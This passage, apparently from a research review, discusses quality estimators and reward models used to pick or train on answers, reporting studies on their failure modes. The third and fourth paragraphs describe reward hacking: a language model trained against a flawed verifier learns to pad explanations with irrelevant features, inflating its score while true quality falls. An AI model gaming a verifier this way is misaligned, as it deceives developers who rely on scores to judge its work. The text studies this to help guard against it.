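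Gui and colleagues use a labelled sample to check whether the top-scoring answers are right more often than average, and limit the number of candidates if they aren't. On new answers from the six problem combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always choosing from 32 candidates. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as this check at predicting where the limit would help, so ranking answers well on the actual task offers some protection. Combining several scoring models may also help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

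Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on a small version of this task. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from three models gave 67.4% accuracy, 5.4 points higher than always using the best single model. They don't report a test with many candidates, where overrated answers would matter more.

### Training on the estimator's scores

An estimator's mistakes matter more when a model is trained to earn high scores from it, because the model can learn to give answers that it overrates. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. A four-billion-parameter language model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision.

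One of the flawed verifiers checked whether the named features were enough to explain the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead of the verifier's score raised true quality to 0.871.

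Verifiers that overrated bad answers did the most damage relative to how often they ranked answers wrongly. Those whose errors left the ranking mostly intact, including a language-model judge, did no harm. The padding verifier hurt quality in all ten replication runs, by widely varying amounts. Most of the flawed verifiers were simple rules rather than trained models, so the results are only indirect evidence about estimators like Pinocchio.

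Hayes and colleagues suggest using Pinocchio's scores to select pairs of answers for preference training and to filter synthetic training data. Pinocchio's scores for a model trained this way can rise even when the model's answers get worse, so developers should grade some of those answers independently.
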